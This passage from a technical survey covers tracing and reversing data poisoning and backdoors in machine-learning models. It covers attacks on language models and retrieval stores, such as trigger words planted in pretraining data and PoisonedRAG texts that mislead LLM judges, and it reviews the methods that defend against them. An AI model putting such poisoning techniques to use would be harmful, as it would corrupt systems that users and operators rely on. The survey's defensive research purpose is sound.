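An earlier paper from the same group, *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, reports even better detection on a simpler task. Its method, RepT, describes each sample by two lists of numbers from one layer of the model. The first is the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, and the second is the direction in which changing the state at the first token of the response would make that response more likely. RepT ranks the training samples by how closely these lists match those of the event. In three backdoored models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, its top ten samples were all poisoned,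 as were at least 99.7 per cent of its top 250. None of the methods based on parameter gradients scored above 0.12 on the scale from 0 to 1.

RepT probably suits backdoors that change how a response begins. It may do worse on a flaw that appears after thirty lines of normal code, since its ranking uses only the first token. Li and colleagues also left RepT out of their later test with decoys, so it is unclear whether it can distinguish a poisoned use of a trigger from a harmless one.

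### A failure in reinforcement learning

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, a program rewards the better ones, and training makes those more likely. The goblins in OpenAI's models came from a reward of this kind. The training samples are the model's own answers, so there is no fixed dataset to search, and an attacker who can influence the rewards can poison the model without writing any text.

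In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behaviour in a model with 1.5 billion parameters to test whether influence methods could find the training answers responsible for it. The behaviour was replying to the made-up word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". After a short warm-up on ten written examples, the model trained for 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. During the first 200 steps, about half of its answers were eligible for a large bonus if they contained "QZXBT". An earlier, closely matched experiment had shown that the boosted answers contributed to the behaviour, because training without them lowered its frequency by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing equally many other answers changed nothing.

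The influence methods, including GAS, picked out boosted answers more than four times as often as chance. But ranking the training steps by gradient length, which uses no information about the behaviour, did about as well, and on two of three runs it matched or beat the best influence method. This is because the training algorithm compares the answers to each prompt with one another, and the model learns nothing from a group with equal rewards. The bonus made rewards unequal, so steps with a bonus had longer gradients. Among the steps in which the model had learned anything, every method performed about as well as random choice.

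Nautiyal then tried to separate answers to the same prompt. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the gradient's direction scored 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in three runs with identical settings. When the second model generated a fresh batch of answers, its score dropped from 0.62 to 0.53. An operator who did a single run could have concluded either that the method works or that it doesn't.

In all three runs, the gradient of the trigger tokens alone pointed in the expected direction, although the signal disappeared in the gradient of the whole answer. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that the trace should measure only the text where the behaviour occurs. The model was small and the planted word artificial, so larger models may behave differently. The second test used new answers because the training logs contained only fingerprints of the original ones. To trace behaviour from reinforcement learning,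 an operator has to save the answers themselves, along with their rewards.

### The cost of searching a pretraining corpus

All these language model tests traced behaviour to fine-tuning or reinforcement learning data. Pretraining datasets are much larger. The 13-billion-parameter model that 250 documents could poison had trained on about 260 billion tokens, equivalent to about 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each. At two bytes per number, storing one full gradient for each document would need nearly 7 million terabytes. Compressing each gradient to 65,536 numbers, as Nautiyal did, reduces this to about 34 terabytes, which a large developer can easily store.

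The computation is harder to avoid. Training adds up the gradients of many documents at a time, so computing them separately takes at least as much computation as another pass through the whole corpus for each checkpoint. After that, tracing a new attack event takes little computation, because it needs only one new gradient per checkpoint and a comparison with the stored ones.

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes DABGO, a method that does not need separate gradients. It makes two altered copies of the model, one trained slightly towards the output in question and one slightly away from it, and compares each training sample's loss under the two. The paper reports strong agreement with the effects of retraining from scratch. DABGO needs almost no storage, but the operator has to run both copies over the corpus for every new event.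 Together, the two runs take roughly two thirds of the arithmetic of one training pass, which is still a lot of computation for a pretraining corpus.

Even a very accurate method would return mostly clean documents. If it found all 250 poisoned ones and wrongly flagged one clean document in 1,000, the list would contain about 260,000 clean documents. The operator could shorten the list by adding up scores for each website or account, since an attacker may not have a separate one for each poisoned document. DABGO can score groups of any size, so it could score each website or account directly.

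In the simplest case, the operator may be able to use an ordinary text search instead of these methods. Each of the 250 documents contained the trigger phrase, so once an attack has revealed the phrase, searching for it finds them all. This fails if the trigger is a topic or a style, or if the operator cannot tell which words in the prompt triggered the behaviour.

### Poisoned documents in retrieval stores

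Many systems built on language models look up information before they answer. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program called a retriever compares the user's question with a store of texts and adds the few most similar ones to the prompt.

PoisonedRAG, a simple attack on such a store, starts each poisoned text with the target question so that the retriever ranks the text highly, and follows it with a passage supporting the wrong answer. Adding five such texts per targeted question to a store of 2.7 million made a system give the attacker's answer to 96 per cent of those questions.

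The attack event is the question and the wrong answer, for example "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and "Tim Cook". The responsible texts must be among those that the retriever ranked highest, so the operator can ignore nearly all of the store. But the operator needs to check more than the texts in the prompt, because if the attacker has planted ten texts and the system retrieves five, deleting the first five lets the system retrieve the others.

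RAGForensics, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, handles this by repeating the search. It retrieves the top five texts and asks a language model whether each one tries to induce the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true. It sets those texts aside, retrieves again without them, and stops once it has found five harmless ones. In tests with three attacks on three datasets, it classified at least 97.4 per cent of the texts correctly and missed at most 3.2 per cent of the poisoned ones. It still worked when the poisoned texts included a sentence claiming that they supported the correct answer.

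A few months later, much the same team tested RAGForensics on four attacks that make a system refuse to answer (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025, *Who Taught the Lie?*). On two datasets it missed 54 to 87 per cent of the poisoned texts, apparently because the instructions in those texts also misled the language model judging them. After the operator deleted everything RAGForensics flagged, the attacks still worked on 55 to 97 per cent of the questions across five datasets.

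Their new method, RAGOrigin, relies less on a language model's verdict:

1. It ranks all texts by similarity to the question and tests them in blocks of five, each time asking the system to answer from that block alone. It stops when half of the blocks tested so far no longer produce the wrong answer.
2. It scores each text in those blocks on three things: how similar it is to the question, how well a small language model can predict the question from it, and how well that model can predict the wrong answer from the text and the question.
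3. It puts the three scores on a common scale, averages them and splits the texts into two clusters. The cluster with the higher average is the suspected poison.

On five datasets with up to 8.8 million texts, RAGOrigin missed at most 1 per cent of the poisoned texts and wrongly flagged at most 3 per cent of the harmless ones it examined. Deleting the flagged texts reduced the success rate of nine attacks from between 69 and 100 per cent of the targeted questions to 0 or 1 per cent. A trace took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors and cost less than a tenth of a cent.

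Splitting texts into two clusters always marks one cluster as suspicious, even if the wrong answer came from the model's own training. To check, the operator can delete the flagged texts and ask the question again. If the answer is still wrong, the cause lies elsewhere and the operator can restore the texts. This removal test, which Poison Forensics can only approximate, is exact for a retrieval store because only the store changes, and it takes one query.

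Deleting the poisoned texts also ends the attack at once, without retraining. The window of use is then almost entirely the time it takes to notice the attack. In the earlier example of an attacker who strikes once a week, instant tracing and repair would cut the average window from 53 weeks to 49.

Deleting a poisoned text from the store doesn't help if a developer has already trained a model on it, or on answers the system gave while the text was there. An attacker who still has access can also replace a deleted text within minutes, because a new one works as soon as the retriever can find it. The operator therefore also has to find and block the account that added the text.

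## Reversing poisoning when every poisoned sample is known

Even if the operator has traced every poisoned sample, so that the identified fraction α is 1, the attack still works until the operator repairs the model.

### What counts as reversal

Let $A(D)$ be the model that a training procedure $A$ produces from the data $D$, and let $S$ be the poisoned samples. Reversal means that the deployed model behaves like $A(D\setminus S)$, the model the operator would have had without the poison. Training involves chance, such as random starting parameters, so even two clean runs give slightly different models. The formal definition therefore compares probabilities. A repair procedure $U$ succeeds, up to small tolerances $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, if for every set $R$ of possible models

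$$\Pr[A(D\setminus S)\in R]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U\in R]+\delta,$$

and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. If both tolerances are zero, the repair is exact, and no test could tell a repaired model from a retrained one.

In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) use "untraining" to mean removing the effect of a given list of training examples, and "unlearning" to mean removing a whole behaviour, including the effect of examples that are not on the list. When the list contains every poisoned sample, the two goals coincide, so this is the easiest version of the repair problem.

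A repaired model can still classify the poisoned samples correctly, and the attack's measured success can stay above zero. In a clean-label attack, the altered picture of a dog still shows a dog, and a retrained model would classify it as one. In *MUBox*, a comparison of 23 unlearning methods, Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025) planted a trigger that made a model assign any image to one class. After retraining without the poison, the model still assigned about 10 per cent of the test images with the trigger to that class, because 10 per cent of them belonged there. A score of zero would have meant that the repair had made the model misclassify the images that belonged to that class.

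### Rollback, retraining and suppression

Rollback, which OpenAI used to undo the flattery in GPT-4o, reverses poisoning only if the restored version was saved before the model trained on its first poisoned sample. It also discards everything the model has since learned from clean data. Checkpoints from a single training run rarely help, because if 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through the training text, the first appears on average after 0.4 per cent of the run, when the model has learned very little. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) mentions a "rewind" method by Mu and Klabjan that comes with guarantees, but the method needs either stored copies of earlier model states or a lot of computation.

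Retraining without the poisoned samples reverses the poisoning by definition, and the only objection is the computation it requires. Training the 13-billion-parameter model that 250 documents could poison takes about $2\times10^{22}$ arithmetic operations. A thousand graphics processors, each doing $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations per second, would need 14 hours. That is manageable, but a model that took a thousand times as much computation would occupy the same machines for more than a year and a half.

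Suppression stops the attack that the operator has seen but leaves some of the poison's effect in the model. Gradient ascent is a common way to do this by accident. It runs training backwards on the poisoned samples so that their loss rises. Suppose the model sees a stop sign with the yellow sticker and gives "speed limit" a probability of 0.98, "give way" 0.015 and "stop" 0.005. A step of gradient ascent lowers the score for "speed limit" and raises the score of every other class in proportion to its current probability. The score for "give way" rises three times as fast as the score for "stop", so the model may end up classifying stop signs with the sticker as "give way".

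*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2026) calls this trigger shifting. An operator who checks only whether the sticker still produces "speed limit" would conclude that the attack is gone. It is safer to check whether adding the sticker changes the answer at all. Chapagain and colleagues train the model to give the same output with and without the trigger, and they report that this shifts predictions less than earlier methods do on three text datasets. They add that their method does not guarantee deletion, because it can only train against triggers it is given.

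### Exact repair at lower cost: SISA

Apart from full retraining, the only exact method in the MUBox comparison is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which Bourtoule and colleagues proposed in 2021. The operator divides the data into parts and trains a separate model on each, and the models vote on every answer. The operator also divides each part into slices, adds them to the training one at a time, and saves a checkpoint after each. To remove a sample, the operator takes the model trained on it back to the last checkpoint before its slice was added, and retrains from there without the sample. The other models weren't trained on the sample, so they don't need to change.

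Suppose the data is divided into ten parts of ten slices each and, for simplicity, that training passes through each slice once. If the only poisoned sample is in the eighth slice of its part, the operator repeats training on three of the 100 slices, or 3 per cent of the original training. For a randomly placed sample, the average is 5.5 per cent.

The saving disappears when the poison is spread across many parts. Five poisoned samples scattered at random affect about four of the ten parts on average, 20 affect almost nine, and 250 affect all of them. With 250, each part contains about 25 poisoned samples, so its first slice is usually affected too and the operator has to repeat nearly all of the training. The operator can prevent this by keeping each supplier's data in a single part. If only one supplier is malicious, the repair never repeats more than a tenth of the original training, and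 the attacker controls only one vote in ten even before the repair.

The operator must set all this up before the first training run. The larger drawback is that each model learns from only a tenth of the data. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues note that exact methods often reduce accuracy, and for a large language model the reduction would probably be too large.

### Eight approximate methods and four kinds of poison

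Most research on unlearning therefore looks for updates that take little computation and bring the model close to the retrained one. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025) tested eight such methods in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. The conditions were generous, with each method given the full list of poisoned samples and up to 10 per cent of the computation used in the original training.

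| Method | What it does |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Continues training on the clean data |
| Noisy gradient descent | Does the same but adds random noise to each step |
| CFk | Continues training only the last three layers |
| EUk | Resets the last three layers and trains them again |
| Gradient ascent | Raises the loss on the poisoned samples |
| NegGrad+ | Raises the loss on the poison while lowering it on clean data |
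| SCRUB | Trains a copy to agree with the old model on clean data and disagree with it on the poison |
| SSD | Weakens the parameters that matter most to the poison |

The image classifier was a ResNet-18 trained for 100 passes through CIFAR-10, with 750 to 1,250 of the 50,000 images poisoned. The language model was GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, fine-tuned for ten passes on 25,000 film reviews from IMDb to judge whether each was positive. The researchers averaged their results over eight runs for the image classifier and usually five for the language model.

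They used four kinds of poison:

- **Accuracy-lowering poison (images):** the attacker picks a bad model in advance and computes samples that cancel the pull of the clean data at that point, so that training has no reason to leave it.
- **Targeted poison (images):** a Witches' Brew attack on a single photograph.
- **Backdoor (text):** wrong answers to the 355 training reviews that mention "Disney" turn the word into a trigger.
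- **Gaussian poison (images and text):** random noise that harms nothing but leaves a measurable trace.

No method removed all the poisons. Results were best against the poison that lowers accuracy. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean test images after ten repair passes.

| Model | 750 poisoned | 1,000 poisoned | 1,250 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, before repair | 81.67 | 77.20 | 69.62 |
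| Gradient descent | 87.71 | 87.57 | 86.69 |
| SCRUB | 85.48 | 85.45 | 84.15 |
| CFk | 71.20 | 72.69 | 63.80 |
| EUk | 49.90 | 50.65 | 43.26 |
| Noisy gradient descent, NegGrad+, gradient ascent | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Retrained without the poison | 89.24 | 89.24 | 89.24 |

Continuing to train on clean data recovered 80 per cent of the lost accuracy with 750 poisoned samples and 87 per cent with 1,250. The length of the repair mattered, since only two passes reached 83.67 per cent with 750 poisoned samples. CFk and EUk left the model worse than the attack had, and the three methods in the second-last row reduced it to random guessing.

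Pawelczyk and colleagues write that SCRUB "completely fails" against this poison, although by their own figures it recovered between half and three quarters of the loss. The accuracy they give for the retrained model also rises from 87.04 to 89.24 per cent as the repair gets longer, when it should stay fixed as a benchmark, so the remaining gap of 1.5 points between gradient descent and retraining is not very certain. They put no limit on how far the attacker could alter the images, and they concede that such attacks may not be realistic.

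Targeted poison was harder to remove. Gradient descent, CFk and EUk kept the classifier accurate but did little or nothing against the attack. Gradient ascent weakened the attack somewhat but reduced accuracy by well over 10 per cent. These results come from fewer cases because Witches' Brew had failed on about 71 of the 100 photographs the researchers targeted, leaving nothing to repair.

None of the methods tested removed the "Disney" backdoor from GPT-2. EUk reduced the model's accuracy to zero, probably because a language model with freshly reset layers can no longer write the answer.

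### The Gaussian noise test

The Gaussian poison works like a dye that a plumber adds to water to find a leak. For each chosen training image $x$, the tester draws random noise $\xi$ with standard deviation $\epsilon$, adds it to the image, keeps the correct label and stores the noise. After training, the tester goes back to the original image without noise and computes the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to its pixels, which shows how the loss would change if each pixel changed. The score of the image is

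$$I=\frac{g^{\top}\xi}{\epsilon\,\lVert g\rVert}.$$

If the model was not trained on the noisy image, $g$ and $\xi$ are independent, and the scores follow a standard normal distribution, which has an average of 0. Training on the noisy image lowers the loss there, so the loss at the original image tends to slope downwards in the direction of the noise, and the average score falls below 0. Perfect unlearning would bring the average back to 0.

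In one test with 750 noisy images, the average score was −0.346 before repair with noisy gradient descent and −0.234 after. Individual scores vary by about 1 either way, so a single image is weak evidence. The average over 750 images varies by only about 0.037, so the repaired model's average was still more than six standard errors from a clean model's.

The next table shows how often a tester could recognise a poisoned image by its score while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of fresh noise. For a retrained model, the recognition rate would be 1 per cent and the accuracy 89.9 per cent.

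| Method | Recognised (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 2.8 | – |
| Gradient descent | 2.8 | 90.2 |
| CFk | 2.7 | 90.2 |
| EUk | 2.6 | 88.8 |
| NegGrad+ | 2.4 | 85.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.8 | 62.1 |
| Noisy gradient descent | 1.5 | 87.3 |

The methods that kept accuracy highest removed almost none of the trace. The signal was weak from the start in GPT-2, where the researchers added the noise to the numbers that represent each token. With 1.5 per cent of the data poisoned, the tester recognised 11.9 per cent of the samples at a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. The partial successes reported on that model are therefore weak evidence that a method removed the trace.

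An operator could do the same in practice by adding noise to a few hundred samples before training and keeping a record of the noise. The scores would then show whether a repair method removes the samples it is told to remove. For ResNet-18, the noise takes about half a minute to prepare, compared with half an hour for a targeted attack and about a week for the accuracy-lowering one. However, the test measures how close the model is to a retrained one, so a model that fails it could still be safe from the actual attack. *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning* (2025) has since adopted the score as one of its success measures.

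### Why a poisoned model can pass a privacy test

Researchers developed many unlearning methods to comply with privacy laws that let people demand the deletion of their data. They usually test these methods with a membership inference attack, which guesses whether a sample was in the training data. The standard version checks whether the model's loss on the sample is unusually low. A method passes if the guesses are no better than chance after unlearning.

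Most of the eight methods did well on this test even though the Gaussian scores showed that the poison still influenced the model. One reason is that the test is weak. Even before any unlearning, it recognised the training samples hardly better than chance at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, so a method could pass without doing anything. Stronger versions of the test require training hundreds of extra models for comparison.

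The test also checks the model on the wrong inputs. For example, an attacker might poison a picture of a dog to change the model's answer for a photograph of a fish. A clean model would also recognise the dog easily, so a low loss on the dog doesn't show whether the poison still has an effect, and the test never checks the fish. *Position* (2026), a paper about the loose use of the word "unlearning", recommends poison as a test because it shows whether the behaviour has gone, not merely whether the model has stopped reproducing particular samples. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) reports that even without poison, slightly altered versions of the forgotten samples can reveal differences between an unlearned model and a retrained one.

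### Two explanations for the failures

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest, first, that poisoned samples move the model further than ordinary samples do, so a short repair cannot fully undo that movement. To check this, they trained a linear classifier (logistic regression) on the features that a clean ResNet-18 computes for CIFAR-10. Such a classifier has a single best solution, which makes distances between models easy to interpret. Removing 384 poisoned samples moved that solution much further than removing 384 random clean ones, for both the targeted and the accuracy-lowering attack.

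Their other suggestion is that poison may shift the model in a direction at right angles to any that clean data can correct. For example, suppose a two-parameter model outputs $w_1\times\text{shape}+w_2\times\text{sticker}$, where "sticker" is 1 if the sign has a yellow sticker and 0 otherwise, and poison has raised $w_2$ to 5. No clean photograph shows a sticker, so the gradient for $w_2$ is always the error times zero, and $w_2$ stays at 5 however long clean training continues. A model retrained on clean data from $w_2=0$ would keep it at 0.

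The usual penalty on large parameters would eventually shrink $w_2$ and remove the backdoor. But with the study's gradient descent settings, and assuming 128 images per step, ten passes would shrink $w_2$ by only about 2 per cent.

The researchers tested this idea on 10,000 artificial samples of 1,000 numbers each. Only the first 50 numbers in each sample carried real information. After they added 1,000 poisoned samples, clean data pushed the model in a direction nearly at right angles to the one it needed to go. When they instead removed 3,200 clean samples, enough to require a shift of the same size, clean data pushed the model in a direction closer to the one it needed.

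Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence comes only from linear models. A deep network changes its features as it trains, so training on clean images can change how it responds to a sticker that none of them contain. The experiment on direction also used the accuracy-lowering attack, which clean training mostly undid in the real network. And if direction were the only problem, methods that train on the poisoned samples should have done clearly better. Gradient ascent weakened some of the poison, but it also ruined the model.

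Later work fits the idea about direction somewhat better. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) derives that, to remove a backdoor completely, a repair must act along the backdoor's direction and at right angles to the clean task. It reports nearly complete removal with a method based on this condition.

### Better results against simple backdoors

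Pawelczyk and colleagues' title, "Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks", is too sweeping for simple backdoors. In the MUBox tests, Li and colleagues added a small square to 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, gave them all the same false label and supplied each unlearning method with the full list of these images. All but five methods made the attack's success rate low and kept the ResNet-18 model accurate. The five included L-CODEC, which made the model assign the false label to every image, and FCS, which left the attack working 35 per cent of the time.

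When the attacker had instead swapped labels between pairs of classes, the results were mixed. After some methods, the model regained accuracy but still reproduced the false labels. Other methods stopped this but damaged the model. SCRUB was among the few that worked well with both 2,500 and 5,000 false labels. The most likely reason for the better results is that these attacks are cruder than Witches' Brew. MUBox also counts only answers in the attacker's original class, so it would miss a trigger that now produces answers in another class.

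Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, removed backdoors from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Their method first makes the backdoor stronger. It trains the poisoned model a little further on 2,000 images with the trigger and the attacker's label, records how the parameters change, and subtracts a multiple of that change from the poisoned model:

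$$\theta_{\text{repaired}}=\theta_{\text{poisoned}}-\alpha'\,(\theta_{\text{stronger}}-\theta_{\text{poisoned}}).$$

The operator chooses $\alpha'$ using a small validation set. This is probably easier to control than gradient ascent, because a loss can't fall below zero but can rise without limit.

On three datasets and three types of trigger, with 3 per cent of the training data poisoned, attack success rates fell from between 91 and 100 per cent to below 2 per cent. The models kept about 96 per cent of their clean accuracy on average. That figure slightly overstates how much of the fine-tuning survived, because CLIP could already do part of the task beforehand. On ImageNet with a square trigger, the poisoned fine-tuning had raised accuracy from 59.6 to 67.2 per cent, and the repair lowered it to 63.9, removing 44 per cent of the gain. The figures include no comparison with a retrained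 model, so they show that the attack stopped working but not that the poisoning was reversed.

Results can depend heavily on the set-up, even when the attack and the repair are nominally the same. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) fine-tuned CIFAR-10 models to remove BadNet backdoors. In a standard benchmark with 10 per cent poison, fine-tuning brought the attack's success rate below 5 per cent in all 11 runs. In their own set-up, with 5 per cent poison, a slightly different network and a small budget of clean data, it reached that level in only one of eight runs. An operator should therefore not rely on a published success rate without repeating the test on a model similar to their own.

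Xu and colleagues also ran the same repairs on models with almost no poison. Seven of the eight methods lowered these models' accuracy too, by between 0.13 and 5.70 percentage points. Some of the accuracy lost in a repair therefore has nothing to do with the poison, and an operator who repairs a model after a false alarm loses that accuracy without any benefit.

### Worse results for gradient ascent

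Mavrothalassitis and colleagues found gradient ascent unreliable even when the samples to forget were ordinary CIFAR-10 images, not poisoned ones. They compared 100 unlearned image classifiers with 100 retrained ones. Most unlearning runs either barely changed the model or broke it. A few looked successful, but only if the experimenter picked the step size and stopping time after seeing the result. An operator would need a retrained model for comparison to do this, which would make unlearning unnecessary.

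They blame the similarity between the samples to forget and the ones to keep. If both sets contain photographs of cats, making the model worse on one set makes it worse on the other. They prove that, in a simplified linear setting, mixing ascent and descent can, from the first step, move the model away from the retrained solution. Poison usually differs more from clean data than a random batch of photographs does, so the result only partly applies to poisoning. It is most relevant to clean-label attacks, whose samples differ least from clean data.

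Language models add a further difficulty because they train in stages. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, studied methods that use only the samples to forget. For a linear model with squared loss, each step of gradient ascent is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\tfrac{2\eta}{k}\,X^{\top}(X\theta-y),$$

where the $k$ rows of $X$ are the inputs to forget, $y$ are their labels and $\eta$ is the step size. Take two models that learned the same data in a different order, and let $\Delta$ be the difference between their parameters. Subtracting one update from the other cancels $y$ and leaves

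$$\Delta\leftarrow\big(I+\tfrac{2\eta}{k}X^{\top}X\big)\,\Delta.$$

The part of the difference between the two models that the samples to forget can affect grows with every step, so the two cannot both end up close to the same retrained model. The proof does not cover methods that also train on the remaining data.

Yu and colleagues saw the same drift in language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, none of them poisoned. Unlearning was usually slowest when the samples to forget had come last in training. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, gradient ascent lowered the log-probability of the unwanted answers by 0.18 in that case, compared with at least 5.3 when the same samples had come earlier. Poison from the latest round of fine-tuning may therefore be hard to unlearn, but rollback works best for that round. The operator can return to the model from before the round and repeat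 it without the poison, which takes much less compute than retraining from the start.

If the poison came in earlier and full retraining takes weeks, the operator can use an approximate method as a stopgap. If retraining takes 30 days, a repair that needs a tenth of the computation takes about three days on the same machines. The operator can test the repaired model by replaying the attack event and other inputs that contain the trigger, then deploy it while retraining continues. For a simple backdoor, this may well stop the attack 27 days sooner than retraining alone. The evidence for clean-label attacks is much less encouraging, and it may be safer to take the affected function offline until the retrained model is ready.

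## Reversing poisoning when only part of it has been found

The repairs in the previous section started from a complete list of the poisoned samples, but a real trace usually misses some, so the identified fraction α is below 1. An operator rarely knows α exactly, since that would require knowing how many samples the attacker planted.

If some poisoned samples have not been found, even retraining may not reverse the poisoning, because those samples are still in the training data and the new model can learn the same behaviour from them. The operator may then use weeks of computation to train a model with the same backdoor as the old one.

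### When retraining brings the attack back

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, measured how large α has to be. In one test, they planted a backdoor by turning a few corner pixels white in 1 per cent of the training images and labelling all of those images as one class. In a second test, they picked two similar classes, such as cats and dogs, and swapped the labels on half of the images in each, which affected 10 per cent of the images in CIFAR-10 and 1 per cent in CIFAR-100. They gave each repair method a random fraction α of the manipulated samples, from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They scored each repair by how often the repaired model correctly classified new images with the trigger, or new images from the two confused classes.

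When the attack swapped labels, retraining worked better the more poisoned samples the operator had found. Against the backdoor attack, retraining brought no improvement until the operator had found 80 per cent of the 500 poisoned images (α = 0.8). The 100 still in the data at that point made up only 0.2 per cent of it.

A simple calculation explains the threshold. If an attack needs $m_0$ poisoned samples and the attacker has planted $m$, retraining ends the attack only if fewer than $m_0$ remain, so the operator needs

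$$(1-\alpha)\,m<m_0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \alpha>1-\frac{m_0}{m}.$$

Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to poison their language models. To leave fewer than that in the training data, the operator would have to find more than half of the poisoned documents if the attacker had planted 500, and more than 95 per cent if the attacker had planted 5,000. An attacker can therefore make retraining much harder to get right by planting more documents than the attack needs.

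Methods that save computation by training further on the remaining data have the same weakness. Fine-tuning and SCRUB both did poorly at removing the backdoor when α was low. SCRUB did well only on a medical scan dataset with two labels, where pushing the model away from the wrong answer leaves only the right one.

### Selective Synaptic Dampening

Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), one of the eight methods in the Pawelczyk study, avoids this problem because it does no training. It looks for parameters that matter much more to the poison than to the rest of the data, and shrinks them. The importance $F_i$ of parameter $\theta_i$ for a set of samples is the average squared derivative of the loss with respect to that parameter. SSD computes it once for the poisoned samples that the operator has found and once for the training data as a whole. If $F_i^{\text{found}}>c\,F_i^{\text{all}}$, it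 replaces the parameter by

$$\theta_i'=\min\!\Big(\lambda\,\frac{F_i^{\text{all}}}{F_i^{\text{found}}},\;1\Big)\,\theta_i ,$$

and it leaves all other parameters alone. The operator chooses the threshold $c$ and the strength $\lambda$. With $c=10$ and $\lambda=1$, a parameter that is 80 times as important to the poison as to the data in general shrinks to an eightieth of its value. One that is three times as important stays the same.

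In the earlier example of a model with one parameter for the shape of a sign and one for the sticker, SSD would immediately find the sticker parameter, because it affects the model's output only on the poisoned photographs.

The method needs few samples because it only estimates averages. If the found samples are typical, it identifies nearly the same parameters from 50 of them as it would from all 500. It treats the missed samples as ordinary data, which makes the backdoor's parameters look slightly more useful than they are, but these samples have little effect on the average because they make up only 1 per cent of the data.

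In the tests by Goel and colleagues, SSD removed the backdoor at α = 0.1, the lowest value they tried. It did nothing against the swapped labels. To find out why, they compared the parameters' importance ratios. With the backdoor, a few parameters had extreme ratios, some around 800, while with swapped labels no ratio reached 200. A white patch gives the model one simple rule to learn, which a few parameters can hold. Swapping cat and dog labels changes how the model represents both animals, and no small group of parameters is responsible for that change.

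SSD succeeded against the backdoor but lowered accuracy on images without the trigger, by 8.94 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.25 on CIFAR-100. Every other method raised that accuracy slightly.

### Potion

Much of this damage turned out to be avoidable. In *Potion*, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) attribute it to two causes. One is noise in the importance estimates. If a parameter's importance for the ordinary data is wrongly estimated as close to zero, the ratio becomes huge and SSD shrinks a parameter that the model needs.

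The other is how Goel and colleagues chose SSD's settings. They gave equal weight to accuracy on a validation set and to the share of found samples for which the model's answer changed. But some of the images that received the trigger already belonged to the attacker's class, about one in ten on CIFAR-10. Their labels are correct, so a repair can change the model's answers for them only by damaging the model. Accuracy is also misleading when measured on data that still contain missed poison, because a good repair makes the model stop predicting the false labels, which lowers the measured accuracy.

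Potion replaces the loss in the importance formula with the length of the model's output vector. This measure needs no labels and, in the form Schoepf and colleagues use, produces fewer extreme values. To choose the threshold, Potion starts with one so high that hardly any parameter changes, then lowers it step by step until the model gives the found samples the attacker's label only a fifth as often as before.

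They tested it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 0.2, 1 and 2 per cent of the data poisoned. The table shows averages over all these cases and over values of α from 0.1 to 1. "Corrected" is the share of images with the trigger that the model classifies correctly, relative to a model retrained without any poison.

| Method | Corrected (%) | Change in accuracy (points) | Corrected from one known sample (%) |
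|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 18.2 | 0 | 18.2 |
| Retraining without the found samples | 40.7 | +0.04 | 19.5 |
| SSD | 83.4 | −5.68 | 18.2 |
| Potion | 93.7 | −1.41 | 68.0 |

As the last column shows, a single identified poisoned image was often enough for Potion to remove most of the backdoor, although the results varied a lot between cases. On CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, the repair took 11 seconds, compared with 141 for retraining. Schoepf and colleagues report that Potion also works on a Vision Transformer, a different type of image model, with wave patterns and a patch that moved between corners as triggers. All of these attacks use a trigger, so the results don't show that Potion can undo the effects of swapped labels.

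### Swapped labels in graph networks

*A Cognac Shot To Forget Bad Memories* (Kolipaka, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) presents Cognac, a method that can repair swapped labels for graph neural networks. These models classify the nodes of a network, such as scientific papers that cite each other. They mix each node's features with those of its neighbours, so one poisoned node can also spoil the answers for the nodes around it. In the tests, the attacker either swapped labels between two classes or added false links between their nodes.

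Cognac starts from the poisoned nodes that the operator knows:

1. It inverts their features and notes which nearby nodes change their output most. A model with $n$ layers passes information along at most $n$ links, so the search can ignore everything further away.
2. It adjusts the model so that these affected nodes look less like the poisoned ones and more like their other neighbours.
3. It raises the loss on the known poisoned labels and lowers it on the rest of the data, with a separate step size for each.

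It then keeps alternating between the last two steps. For an affected node $v$, an ordinary neighbour $p$ and a poisoned node $q$, step 2 minimises

$$-\log\sigma(z_v^{\top}z_p)-\log\sigma(-z_v^{\top}z_q),$$

where $z$ is the list of numbers by which the model represents a node and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is low if $z_v$ points the same way as $z_p$ and away from $z_q$.

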